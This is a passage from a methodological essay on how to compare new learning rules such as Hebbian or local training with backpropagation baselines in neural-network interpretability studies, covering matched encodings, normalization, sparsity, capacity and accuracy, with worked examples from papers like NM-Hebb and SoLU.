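|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Whitened pixels | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

A paper that tested each rule on its usual input, whitened pixels for the local rule and raw pixels for backpropagation, would report scores of 0.50 and 0.44 and attribute the 0.06 gain to local learning. When both rules get the same input, the local rule scores only 0.02 higher than backpropagation on whitened pixels and 0.14 lower on raw pixels. Whitening adds 0.20 under the local rule and 0.04 under backpropagation, so the effect of the rule depends on the input. Whitened pixels score 0.38 even without a network (first column), which is higher than the local rule's score on raw pixels.

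Each encoding has to be identical across rules, including details such as ε. The simplest way to ensure this is to compute the whitening matrix once from the training images and reuse it everywhere. The matrix can come from a different dataset, since Falez and colleagues found that whitening computed on one set of photographs changed accuracy on another by less than 0.6 points.

For spike codes, a network trained with backpropagation can receive the spike times or counts as ordinary numbers, with the same noise as the other network's input. The targets need to match too, so a fair grid-cell comparison would train networks with each rule on coordinates and on both kinds of place cell. Testing several image sizes takes much less compute, because the same trained networks only have to be evaluated again.

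Some training rules will fail with some encodings. STDP learns little of use from raw pixels, and a local rule may be unable to use a particular target. These failures are worth reporting because they show that the rule depends on its encoding, but they don't prevent the most important comparison, which is to run backpropagation on the new method's inputs. This is nearly always possible, and if backpropagation's units become just as interpretable, the encoding is enough to explain the gain in interpretability.

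## Matching normalization, sparsity and regularization

Whitening rescales the input once, before training. Most networks also rescale or suppress activity inside their layers, which more directly affects which units fire on which images. New learning rules often depend on such mechanisms, so a baseline without them will have different activity even if the learning rule makes no difference.

### How each mechanism changes which units fire

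Batch normalization compares a unit with itself on other images. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, give the formula

BN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's values over the current batch, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. Suppose a rectified unit has summed inputs of 2, 3, 4 and 7 on four images. Without normalization it fires on all four. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1.87, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the values become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, and the unit fires only on the last image. With β = 1 it fires on three. Batch normalization therefore has no fixed effect on sparsity, because the network can learn a β that makes a unit fire often or rarely.

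Layer normalization uses the same formula, but takes the mean and standard deviation over all the units in a layer for a single input. If four units receive inputs of 2, 3, 4 and 7 on one image, only the fourth unit fires. If the fourth unit's input drops to 3, the normalized values are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0, so the third unit fires even though its own input is still 4.

Weight normalization acts on the weights. It replaces a weight vector v with g·v/‖v‖, where g is a learned length, so with g = 1 the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). A related method, weight standardization, also subtracts the average weight. Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, show why the average matters. If a unit's N inputs all have the same distribution, then

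mean summed input = N × mean input × mean weight.

Rectified inputs are never negative, and their mean is about 0.4 if the values follow a standard normal distribution before rectification. For a unit with 1,152 inputs, an average weight of only 0.001 shifts the summed input by 1,152 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.46. With the usual random starting weights, this shift is more than half the summed input's standard deviation, so the unit fires on about 71% of inputs instead of 50%. Subtracting the average weight from each weight removes the shift.

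Winner-take-all competition keeps the k most active units in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 the activities (2, 3, 4, 7) become (0, 0, 0, 7). In Hebbian networks, competition also determines which units learn. Nimmo and Mondragón (2025) distinguish hard competition, in which only a few units update their weights, from soft competition, in which all do. If soft competition uses a softmax to divide the update, each unit's share is proportional to e^x, where x is its activity, and the fourth unit gets 93%.

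Activation penalties add a term to the loss that depends on unit activity. The L1 penalty is λΣ|a|, where a is a unit's activity, so for activities (2, 3, 4, 7) it is 16λ. It pushes every active unit down at the same rate, so weak units reach zero first. Lowering each activity by 3, stopping at zero, leaves (0, 0, 1, 4). A squared penalty, λΣa², pushes each unit down in proportion to its activity. It might halve them all to (1, 1.5, 2, 3.5), which is no sparser by Hoyer's formula. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes other versions that push a unit's average activity towards a small target such as 0.05.

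### What they do to interpretability scores

Several experiments changed only these mechanisms and kept backpropagation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, four of each, and measured class selectivity as

(μmax − μrest)/(μmax + μrest),

where μmax is a unit's average activity for its favourite class and μrest is its average for the others. Batch normalization made the units substantially less selective. But it also increased the mutual information between a unit's activity and the class, so the units held more information about classes in a form that this index misses.

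*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also found that individual units carry less class information with batch normalization, and that far fewer units are interpretable with dropout. These results fit the drop in concept detectors that Bau and colleagues found when they added batch normalization to AlexNet. Batch normalization therefore puts baselines at a disadvantage on class selectivity too, and dropout can cause a similar disadvantage.

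The effect on sparsity is less predictable. Potgieter and colleagues counted zero activities and found that batch normalization made a small network trained on MNIST less sparse in every layer except the last, but made VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 more sparse. The VGG comparison is also confounded, because the normalized networks used a learning rate ten times higher and were more accurate (86.0% against 79.4%).

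Researchers can also train for a score directly. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that rewards or penalizes class selectivity. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every model they tried. Since adding a loss term to ordinary training can move this score so far in either direction, a difference in selectivity is weak evidence for a new learning rule unless a similar penalty was also available for the baseline.

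### Why local rules often need help

Under a plain Hebbian rule, weights grow without limit unless decay or normalization stops them. For a linear unit with a single constant input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by a factor of nearly 13,800 in 100 steps.

Hebbian units in a layer also tend to learn the same feature if they all receive the same inputs and follow the same rule. Competition or inhibition between units keeps their features different. *Learning Sparse, Distributed Representations using the Hebbian Principle* (2016) describes normalizing the inputs as common practice in Hebbian learning, and bases its own method on a winner-take-all rule.

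In some methods, the sparsity penalty can't be separated from the learning rule. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2015) derives local updates from a cost function that includes a sparsity penalty, and the network learns Gabor filters from natural images. Removing the penalty would change the rule, so the same rule can't be tested without it. The alternative control is to minimize the same cost by backpropagation.

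### NM-Hebb and its "Hebbian" term

Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, claim that Hebbian plasticity makes image classifiers both more accurate and more interpretable. They train in two phases. Phase 1 adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

R = (1/C) Σ (ā − w̄)²,

where the sum runs over the C filters of one chosen layer, ā is a filter's average activity over the batch and all image positions, and w̄ is its average weight. Phase 2 continues training on pairs of images. It adds a metric-learning loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart in the activity of the second-to-last layer, and a penalty for moving far from the phase 1 weights.

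NM-Hebb changes the objective but still minimizes it by stochastic gradient descent, with gradients running through the whole network. It therefore can't show what a local update rule does.

The term is hardly Hebbian even as an objective. For a rectified filter with n weights, the derivative of (ā − w̄)² with respect to one weight is

2(ā − w̄)(x̄ − 1/n),

where x̄ is the input arriving through that weight, averaged over all positions but set to zero wherever the filter is silent. When ā is greater than w̄ and x̄ is greater than 1/n, gradient descent lowers the weight. A connection between two active units gets weaker, which is the opposite of Hebb's rule.

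Whether ā usually exceeds w̄ depends on the size of the average weights. In ResNet-18, the term acts on a layer whose filters have 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights each. The standard initialization gives these weights a standard deviation of about 0.042, so their average is typically about 0.042/√1,152 = 0.0012. A batch-normalized, rectified unit starts with an average activity of about 0.40. The penalty is therefore (0.40 − 0.0012)² = 0.159, compared with 0.160 if w̄ were left out. At least at the start of training, the term is nearly identical to a penalty on squared average activity.

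Training could change this, but probably not by much. The average weight can't exceed the root-mean-square weight, so w̄ could reach 0.40 only if the weights grew about tenfold. Miličević and Grbić don't report their trained networks' average weights, which would be easy to compute.

They also don't specify whether ā is the activity before or after batch normalization. If it is the raw output of the filter, then by the formula from Brock and colleagues, ā is about 1,152 × 0.4 = 460 times w̄. The penalty would then push the average weight towards zero, much as weight standardization does, and the batch normalization that follows would cancel most of the effect. On either reading, w̄ changes the size of the penalty by less than 1%, so comparing a filter's activity with its own weights has almost no effect.

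The gate that controls the term is a tiny network that takes the current classification loss and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies R. Miličević and Grbić intend the gate to open when the error is high. But they train it on the same total loss, and since R is never negative, closing the gate always lowers that loss. A plot of the gate's value during training would show whether the term remained active.

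### What NM-Hebb's results can support

The table gives the results for ResNet-18. Texture filters are those of the last block's 512 filters that match a texture in Broden with an IoU of at least 0.05.

| | Ordinary training | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture filters, CIFAR-10 | 74 | 285 | 314 |
| Texture filters, CIFAR-100 | 58 | 185 | 201 |
| Texture filters, TinyImageNet | 65 | 210 | 225 |
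| High-activation fraction, CIFAR-10 | 0.480 | 0.271 | 0.189 |
| "Speckle" filters, CIFAR-10 | 64% | 28% | 18% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | Not reported | 93.7% |

The high-activation fraction is the share of images on which a filter's peak response is at least 80% of its highest peak on any image. Miličević and Grbić treat a lower fraction as a sign of a more selective filter, but a penalty on activity can lower it without changing what the filter detects. Suppose a filter's peaks on five images are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. Three reach the threshold of 8, so the fraction is 0.6. If the penalty lowers every response by 5, the peaks become 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only two reach the new threshold of 4. The fraction falls to 0.4, although the filter still ranks the images in the same order. Miličević and Grbić measured this fraction in the layer that the penalty acts on, where such a shift is most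 likely.

The speckle rate is meant to count filters that look like noise. A filter counts if at least 60% of its power lies beyond half the maximum spatial frequency and it has no clear orientation. On a 3 × 3 grid, every frequency except the average lies beyond half the maximum. Unless Miličević and Grbić padded the filters before the calculation, every filter passes the 60% threshold, and the speckle rate measures only orientation.

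The texture result is harder to explain away. Network Dissection's separate thresholds rule out a uniform shift or rescaling as the cause, and the increase from 74 to 285 is very large, so the filters must have learned something different. It is less clear that they became more interpretable in general. Miličević and Grbić counted matching filters, not distinct textures, so many of the 314 filters could respond to the same few textures. Their test also covered only textures, after they found that few filters reached the threshold for other kinds of concept, and it included no untrained network.

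Two missing control arms would show where the gains come from. The first is the same training with w̄ set to zero, which leaves a plain activity penalty. This arm is the more important of the two for the interpretability claim, because 211 of the 240 extra texture filters on CIFAR-10 (88%) came from Phase 1. If it also produced about 285 texture filters, the Hebbian description would be unnecessary.

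The second is metric learning alone, with the same total amount of training. It matters more for accuracy and class grouping, which Miličević and Grbić attribute mostly to phase 2. They compared NM-Hebb with another metric-learning method, supervised contrastive learning, which reached 89.8%. But that method uses a different loss, and they gave no texture counts for it. On CIFAR-10, NM-Hebb trains for up to 50 epochs in each phase. Miličević and Grbić write that all models had the same schedules, but they don't say whether the baseline also got a second 50 epochs.

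### When an anti-Hebbian update is a penalty

An anti-Hebbian rule weakens connections between units that are active together. For a linear unit with output y = w · x, the update is Δw = −ηyx. The gradient of ½y² with respect to w is yx, so this update is exactly gradient descent on a squared activity penalty. Replacing y with its sign in the update gives gradient descent on an L1 activity penalty instead.

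In *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder*, Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the token embeddings of a small language model, using winner-take-all Hebbian learning with anti-Hebbian updates and no backpropagated gradients. The units became highly selective. Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev argue that this happened because the Hebbian updates approximately minimize reconstruction error, while the anti-Hebbian updates act like the L1 or L2 penalties of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

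If *Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* is right, the selectivity comes from an objective that backpropagation can also minimize. In the paper's own comparison, a standard autoencoder trained by backpropagation reconstructed the embeddings better. The paper suggests that the Hebbian model's approximate, hand-tuned "regularization" may be the cause. A fair test of interpretability would match the two autoencoders on the number of active features and then compare their selectivity. It would also measure the selectivity of the embeddings themselves, since the language model had already learned them.

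*Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) openly makes the Hebbian part an objective. In each chosen block, it rewards

(average of the K largest activities) − λ × (average of the rest)

and combines this with the ordinary classification loss. For activities of 2, 3, 4 and 7, with K = 1 and λ = 0.5, the reward is 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. The resulting activity is sparser than the baseline's.

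### Hebbian-looking updates from weight decay

It is tempting to check whether a network really learns by a Hebbian rule by seeing whether its weight changes look Hebbian. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that this test can fail badly. The cause is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

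ΔW = G − γW,

where G is the learning signal from any rule at all and γ now stands for the strength of the decay. Once training has settled, the average change is close to zero, so the average of G must be close to γW. In other words, the learning signal has to keep rebuilding what the decay removes.

A Hebbian update also tends to enlarge existing weights. If a layer's output is y = Wx, the average Hebbian update is the average of yxᵀ. Its inner product with γW is γ times the average of ‖y‖², which is positive whenever the layer is active. The learning signal therefore points partly in the Hebbian direction, whatever rule produced it.

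Koplow and colleagues measured the alignment as a cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a small regression network trained by ordinary gradient descent, the alignment rose from −0.10 without weight decay to 0.59 with strong decay. When they replaced the learning signal with the output of a random network, which contains nothing useful to learn, the alignment still rose from 0.00 to 0.50. But in a transformer trained with the random signal it reached only 0.09, and some layers of larger networks became anti-Hebbian.

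These results don't measure interpretability, but they affect how researchers should design comparisons. Hebbian-looking updates don't show that a Hebbian mechanism produced a network's readable units. Both networks also need the same weight decay, because it changes the learning signal as well as the size of the weights. Koplow and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty on activity can push updates towards anti-Hebbian alignment instead, as the gradient of ½y² would suggest.

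### Softmax linear units and the features that normalization restored

The best-documented case of normalization undercutting an interpretability gain involves a new activation function, not a new learning rule. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, researchers at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of language models compete. Their function, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

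SoLU preserves activity concentrated in one neuron and suppresses activity spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0).

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization after SoLU restored performance. The researchers still measured neuron activations before this added normalization, and compared 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from a standard model at each of five sizes. The raters were among the paper's authors, but they didn't know which model each neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of standard ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

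The added normalization probably brought back some of what SoLU had suppressed. It turns the concentrated pattern (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) and the spread-out pattern (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). Both results have a length of 2, so the spread-out pattern reaches the next layer as strongly as the concentrated one. Someone reading the neurons before normalization would see the spread-out pattern at about a tenth of the strength of the concentrated one, and could easily miss it.

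The algebra makes the problem clearer. Softmax divides every e^x by the same total, and layer normalization cancels any common factor, so

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × e^x).

The total makes neurons suppress one another, but it doesn't affect the model's output. It only changes the numbers that the researchers were reading. A model using x × e^x would behave identically, but its neurons would look different.

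Elhage and colleagues raised this problem themselves and looked for evidence of it. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result is consistent with the algebra.

They also trained a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU, a control that many papers lack. It scored about halfway between the other two, so normalization alone may explain a good part of the gain. But with only 60 neurons, the 95% interval around its 47% score is roughly 35% to 60%, so normalization could explain none of the gain or all of it.

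Elhage and colleagues have since come to consider their measure a poor guide for experiments that aim at monosemantic models, because it used only the text that activated a neuron most strongly. Anthropic's later work on sparse autoencoders examined the full range of activity instead.

Other researchers have tried to remove layer normalization. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, explains that its division by the standard deviation makes it harder to trace how one part of a model affects another. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the removal to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Applying the same procedure to a SoLU model would be a useful test. If performance fell back to that of a smaller model, the normalization was probably restoring features that the model needed.

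### Controls for normalization and activity

The simplest control is to give both networks the same normalization in the same place. If the new rule can't run without a particular normalization, the baseline should use it too. If the new rule can't use the baseline's normalization, the comparison needs an extra baseline without it. Changing the normalization may also mean changing the architecture of both networks. *Beyond BatchNorm* (2021) reports that standard ResNets became unstable when weight normalization replaced batch normalization. The SoLU case is a reason to score the units both before and after each normalization layer.

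To match activity levels, a researcher can train the baseline with several values of k or λ, plot interpretability against the fraction of active units, and compare the networks where that fraction is equal. Suppose, hypothetically, that a local rule leaves 5% of units active and has a selectivity of 0.50, while ordinary backpropagation leaves 30% active and has a selectivity of 0.30. If backpropagation with 5% active reaches 0.48, sparse activity is enough to produce nearly all of the gain. The networks should match in each layer, both in how often each unit fires and in how many units fire at once. The unmatched result is also worth reporting, because the local rule may have caused the sparsity.

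The last control is to add the new method's penalty or competition to a network that learns by backpropagation. *Training for Interpretability*, a small experiment by hisku, tested changes of this kind. It trained variants of a six-layer language model on children's stories and scored how many kinds of context each neuron responded to. Keeping only the top 10% of neurons active reduced this score by about 30% and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 19.8 to 20.5. An L1 penalty reduced the score by only 5% and raised perplexity by 3 points. A penalty on correlations between neurons made them about 40% less correlated but 15% more polysemantic.

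The top-10% result needs some caution because about 35% of the neurons never fired. A manual check found 9 of 20 neurons clearly monosemantic, against 5 of 20 in the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Sparse autoencoders also reconstructed the activity less accurately. But the experiment still shows that the choice of penalty matters a lot. A baseline with an L1 penalty would be a weak control for a local rule that uses winner-take-all competition, so the baseline should use the same kind of competition.

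Using the same weight decay coefficient γ in both networks doesn't guarantee the same effect, because a local rule may produce much larger or smaller updates than backpropagation. A decay that barely affects one network could outweigh the learning updates in the other. It is more informative to test several values of γ for each network and compare networks whose weights end up at a similar size than to match the coefficient.

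## Matching capacity, accuracy and tuning effort

Even with the same normalization and weight decay, a network trained with a new method often differs from its baseline in number of units, accuracy and tuning effort. Diehl and Cook's spiking network, for example, used 6,400 excitatory neurons to recognize ten digits, which an ordinary classifier can do well with a few hundred hidden units. If the spiking neurons turned out to be easier to interpret, the reason could be their number rather than the training method.

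### Why the number of units matters

The usual argument is that a network with fewer features to store per unit has less need for superposition. A toy network that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 makes this precise. It receives a list x of n feature values, squeezes them into m hidden units and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, b is a list of biases, and column i of W is the direction that stands for feature i.

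Suppose there are two features and one hidden unit, and each feature is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. It can instead use W = (1, −1) with no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens on 0.25% of inputs and gives a squared error of 2, or 0.005 on average. Superposition makes the error ten times smaller, but the unit responds to two unrelated features. With a second hidden unit, the network could store both features separately and make no errors.

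In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved how much superposition can help an autoencoder that has no biases and cubes its outputs instead of using ReLU. They measured how much the network lowers the squared error compared with always outputting zeros. If the network has m hidden units and each feature is present with probability p, the best network without superposition achieves a reduction of order pm. With superposition, the reduction is of order pm³ when there are more than m³ features and p is below about 1/m³. For ten hidden units, that is about a hundredfold advantage, ignoring constants. With a linear output, the reduction is at most of order pm, even with superposition. So a training method that comes with a different activation function may also change how much a network gains from superposition.

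These results describe the best possible network. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU version on 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were present on average. They estimated how many features each network represented with the participation ratio

r = (Σs²)²/Σs⁴,

where the sums run over features and s is the length of a feature's direction. Three features with lengths 1, 1 and 0.1 give r = 2.02, so the very weak one hardly counts.

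Narrow networks left out many features, even though all the features were equally important. Wider networks represented more of them, until at a critical width they represented all 10,000. The number of features per unit, r/m, rose with width, peaked near the critical width and then fell. Widening a network that is very short of capacity can therefore increase superposition, because the network uses the new units to store features it had been leaving out. This means the wider of two networks doesn't always have fewer features per unit.

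The critical width grows in proportion to E·ln(n/E), where E is the average number of features present at once. For Guo and colleagues' network, this expression equals 265, and the critical width is that number times a constant of order one. Doubling E to 100 would raise the expression to 461. The transition occurs because leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width m, while storing it causes interference that shrinks as 1/m. Below the critical width, omitting some features gives a lower loss than storing them.

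The interference depends on how much the directions overlap. If r features of equal length share m units, their average squared overlap is at least

(r − m)/(m(r − 1)).

For 100 features this gives 0.040 with 20 units, 0.010 with 50 units and zero with 100.

Having enough units can remove the pressure to mix features, but it doesn't guarantee that the units will be monosemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons also arise when features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. The rotated AlexNet was an extreme case. Something other than capacity has to align the features with units.

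### What to count as capacity

Papers most often match networks by parameter count, which is easy to report but a poor guide to how crowded a layer's features are. For example, with ten classes, Mono-Forward's scoring matrices add 10,000 weights to each layer of 1,000 units, but no units to store features.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of width separately from the number of parameters. They trained a small network to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully switched on. With eight hidden neurons, it reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron into two, gave each half a different part of the inputs, and removed a few of the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same. After further training, accuracy was 99.4% when the split kept each group of four together and 88.7% when the split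 was random.

A random split helps because two groups interfere fully only if all eight of their inputs reach the same neuron. When each neuron becomes α neurons, each input has a 1/α chance of going to any particular one, but there are α times as many neurons where full interference could occur. The expected number of such cases is therefore multiplied by α × α⁻⁸ = α⁻⁷, which is 1/128 for α = 2. The experiment shows that parameter count and width are different, but it doesn't isolate width, since each new neuron also has fewer inputs. The benefit was largest when neurons were scarce and levelled off beyond about 16 groups.

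Dead units inflate sparsity scores and also reduce a layer's effective width. If 600 of the 1,000 units in a layer trained with the new method never fire, a baseline with 1,000 live units has 2.5 times as many working units. This would tend to hide a benefit of the new method. Also training a 400-unit baseline would show how much the difference matters.

The capacity a task needs is the hardest quantity to estimate. Toy networks with more features than units run close to full capacity, according to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), but a wide classifier on an easy dataset may have plenty to spare. The capacity needed also depends on the objective. An autoencoder has to keep image features that a supervised Forward-Forward layer can ignore, so a width that is barely enough for the autoencoder can be more than the Forward-Forward layer needs. A practical way to estimate the requirement is to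 train each method at several widths and see where its loss stops improving.

### A study in which feature number rivalled the algorithm

The classic demonstration that such choices can outweigh the learning algorithm is about accuracy. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared four ways of learning features from small image patches without labels:

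- a sparse autoencoder, trained by backpropagation with a penalty on average activity;
- a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, trained by a different, approximate method with a similar penalty;
- k-means clustering, in which each feature is the centre of a cluster of patches;
- a Gaussian mixture, which fits the patches with overlapping bell-shaped clusters.

Each algorithm was tested in the same system, which applied the learned features to patches across each image, added up each feature's responses within each quarter of the image, and gave the totals to a linear classifier. Coates and colleagues varied the number of features from 100 to 1,600, the stride (the distance between neighbouring patches) from one to eight pixels, and the receptive field (the width of a patch) from 6 to 12 pixels. They also ran each algorithm with and without whitening, which was crucial for the two clustering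 methods and had mixed effects on the others.

Nearly every algorithm improved as the number of features grew. Increasing the stride from one pixel to two lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and a stride of four lowered it by at least 5. On a 32-pixel image with 6-pixel patches, a stride of one gives 27 × 27 = 729 patches and a stride of two gives 196, so the classifier receives much less information about the image. Patches of 6 pixels worked best overall.

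The table shows the final test accuracies with whitening, a stride of one, 6-pixel patches and, except in the last row, 1,600 features. NORB is a set of photographs of toys. The Gaussian mixture is missing because it was too slow and difficult to train with more than 800 features.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
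| K-means, "hard" | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, "triangle" | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, "triangle", 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

The two k-means versions learn their clusters in the same way and differ only in how they turn distances into activity. The hard version outputs 1 for the nearest cluster and 0 for the rest. The triangle version outputs

max(0, μ − z),

where z is the distance from the patch to the cluster's centre and μ is the average distance to all the centres, so roughly half the features are active. On CIFAR-10, this change of activation function was worth 9.3 points. The choice between the autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine was worth 1.0, less than the 1.7 points that k-means gained from having more features. Someone who compared a hard k-means network with an autoencoder would conclude that the autoencoder learns better features, and someone who used the triangle version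 would conclude the opposite.

K-means also had an advantage in tuning, since it has no settings beyond the shape of the network. The autoencoder and the Boltzmann machine have several, and Coates and colleagues could retune them only for each patch size, not for every number of features. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

Coates and colleagues displayed samples of the learned filters but didn't measure interpretability. On whitened patches, k-means produced sharp, localized edge filters much like those of the autoencoder. This is weak evidence that readable first-layer filters don't require any particular learning algorithm. An equivalent experiment that used selectivity or a test with people as its outcome would be useful.

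### Weaker networks can look simpler

Networks trained with alternative methods are often less accurate than those trained with backpropagation, and a network that has learned less may be easier to describe. For example, a unit that responds to any dark blob is easy to explain. After more training, it might respond only to dark blobs with fur around them, except on birds. The unit is now more useful but harder to summarize, so a method that stopped at the earlier stage would score higher on interpretability because its network had learned less.

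Some papers try to deal with low accuracy by scoring each network only on the images it classifies correctly, which can make the comparison worse. Suppose a unit fires on 80 of 100 cat photographs and 30 of 100 dog photographs, and the network misclassifies those 30 dogs as cats. Dropping the misclassified images removes every dog photograph that activated the unit, so the unit appears to respond only to cats. The less accurate network has more such images to drop, so its score rises more. The networks are also scored on different images, and the less accurate one keeps mostly easy, typical ones. Scoring every network on the same images, whether or not it classifies them correctly, avoids both problems.

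### Does capability predict what people understand?

Tests with people don't show that more accurate networks are always harder to interpret, so researchers can't simply correct for accuracy. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared models whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and found that interpretability varied much less. The newest models were less interpretable than GoogLeNet, the oldest.

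In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues checked how well people could do on the two-choice image test described earlier without useful examples. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the original study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. After subtracting these baselines, the transformer is ahead, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

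Colin and colleagues therefore used two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating wrong answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers and showed people examples of what activated a feature. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature in a new image (localizability) or described it in their own words (semanticity). The researchers used a language model to measure how well different people's descriptions agreed, and an image-and-text model to measure how well each description fitted the images. To keep the features comparable, they used the same 559 images for every transformer and chose the three features that mattered most to its classification of each image. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

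| Model | How it learned | Localizability | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | From labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | From labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | From images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | From images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | From images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | From images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

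The four models trained without class labels were more accurate on ImageNet but less interpretable than ViT-B, which is about the same size. DINOv2 came last on both measures in the table, yet people were most confident in their descriptions of its features, so their confidence is evidently a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

Colin and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that interpretability is uncorrelated with performance. With six models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (outlining the objects in an image) were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be less interpretable. The models also differed in training data. The study does show that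 accuracy isn't enough to predict interpretability, since DINOv2 and SigLIP were about as accurate as CLIP but roughly 8 points lower on localizability.

Locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image, did predict the scores. Its correlation was 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with how well descriptions fitted the images. The scoring itself favours larger targets. The formula gives 0.5 to a click on a spot of average activity. If a fraction q of the image is below average, random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5q on average. That is 0.35 for a concentrated feature with q = 0.8, compared with 0.50 for a spread-out feature with q = 0.5. The other good predictor was whether a model grouped objects into broad categories as people do, which had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability. Agreement with people about fine visual similarities didn't help predict the scores.

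A new training method could easily change locality, for example by shrinking receptive fields or making neighbouring positions compete. A comparison should therefore measure locality as well as accuracy in both networks.

### Equal size, equal loss or whole curves

Networks matched on parameters or width can still differ in accuracy, so the less accurate one may look simpler. Matching on compute is fair when the compute budget is fixed, but it can leave one network undertrained.

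Comparing networks at equal loss deals with the accuracy problem most directly, but the result depends on how the stronger network is weakened. Making it smaller may crowd its features. Stopping it early may leave it without features that appear late, as AlexNet's object detectors do. Early stopping also ends training before the learning rate has decayed. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate decays, so it is safer to compare finished runs, each with a schedule planned for its length.

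It is better to train each method at several sizes and plot interpretability against loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that backpropagation networks of three sizes have losses of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and selectivities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.36. A network trained with a local rule has a loss of 0.25 and a selectivity of 0.46. Its selectivity is 0.10 higher than that of the lowest-loss backpropagation network, but a backpropagation network with a loss of 0.25 would also have a selectivity of about 0.46. Both methods therefore lie on the same curve, whereas a real gain would put the local rule above it. If the local rule never reaches the baseline's lowest losses, the curves can be compared only over the range of losses they share.

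### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers made this kind of comparison in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They trained small language models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They still trained the models by backpropagation with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately.

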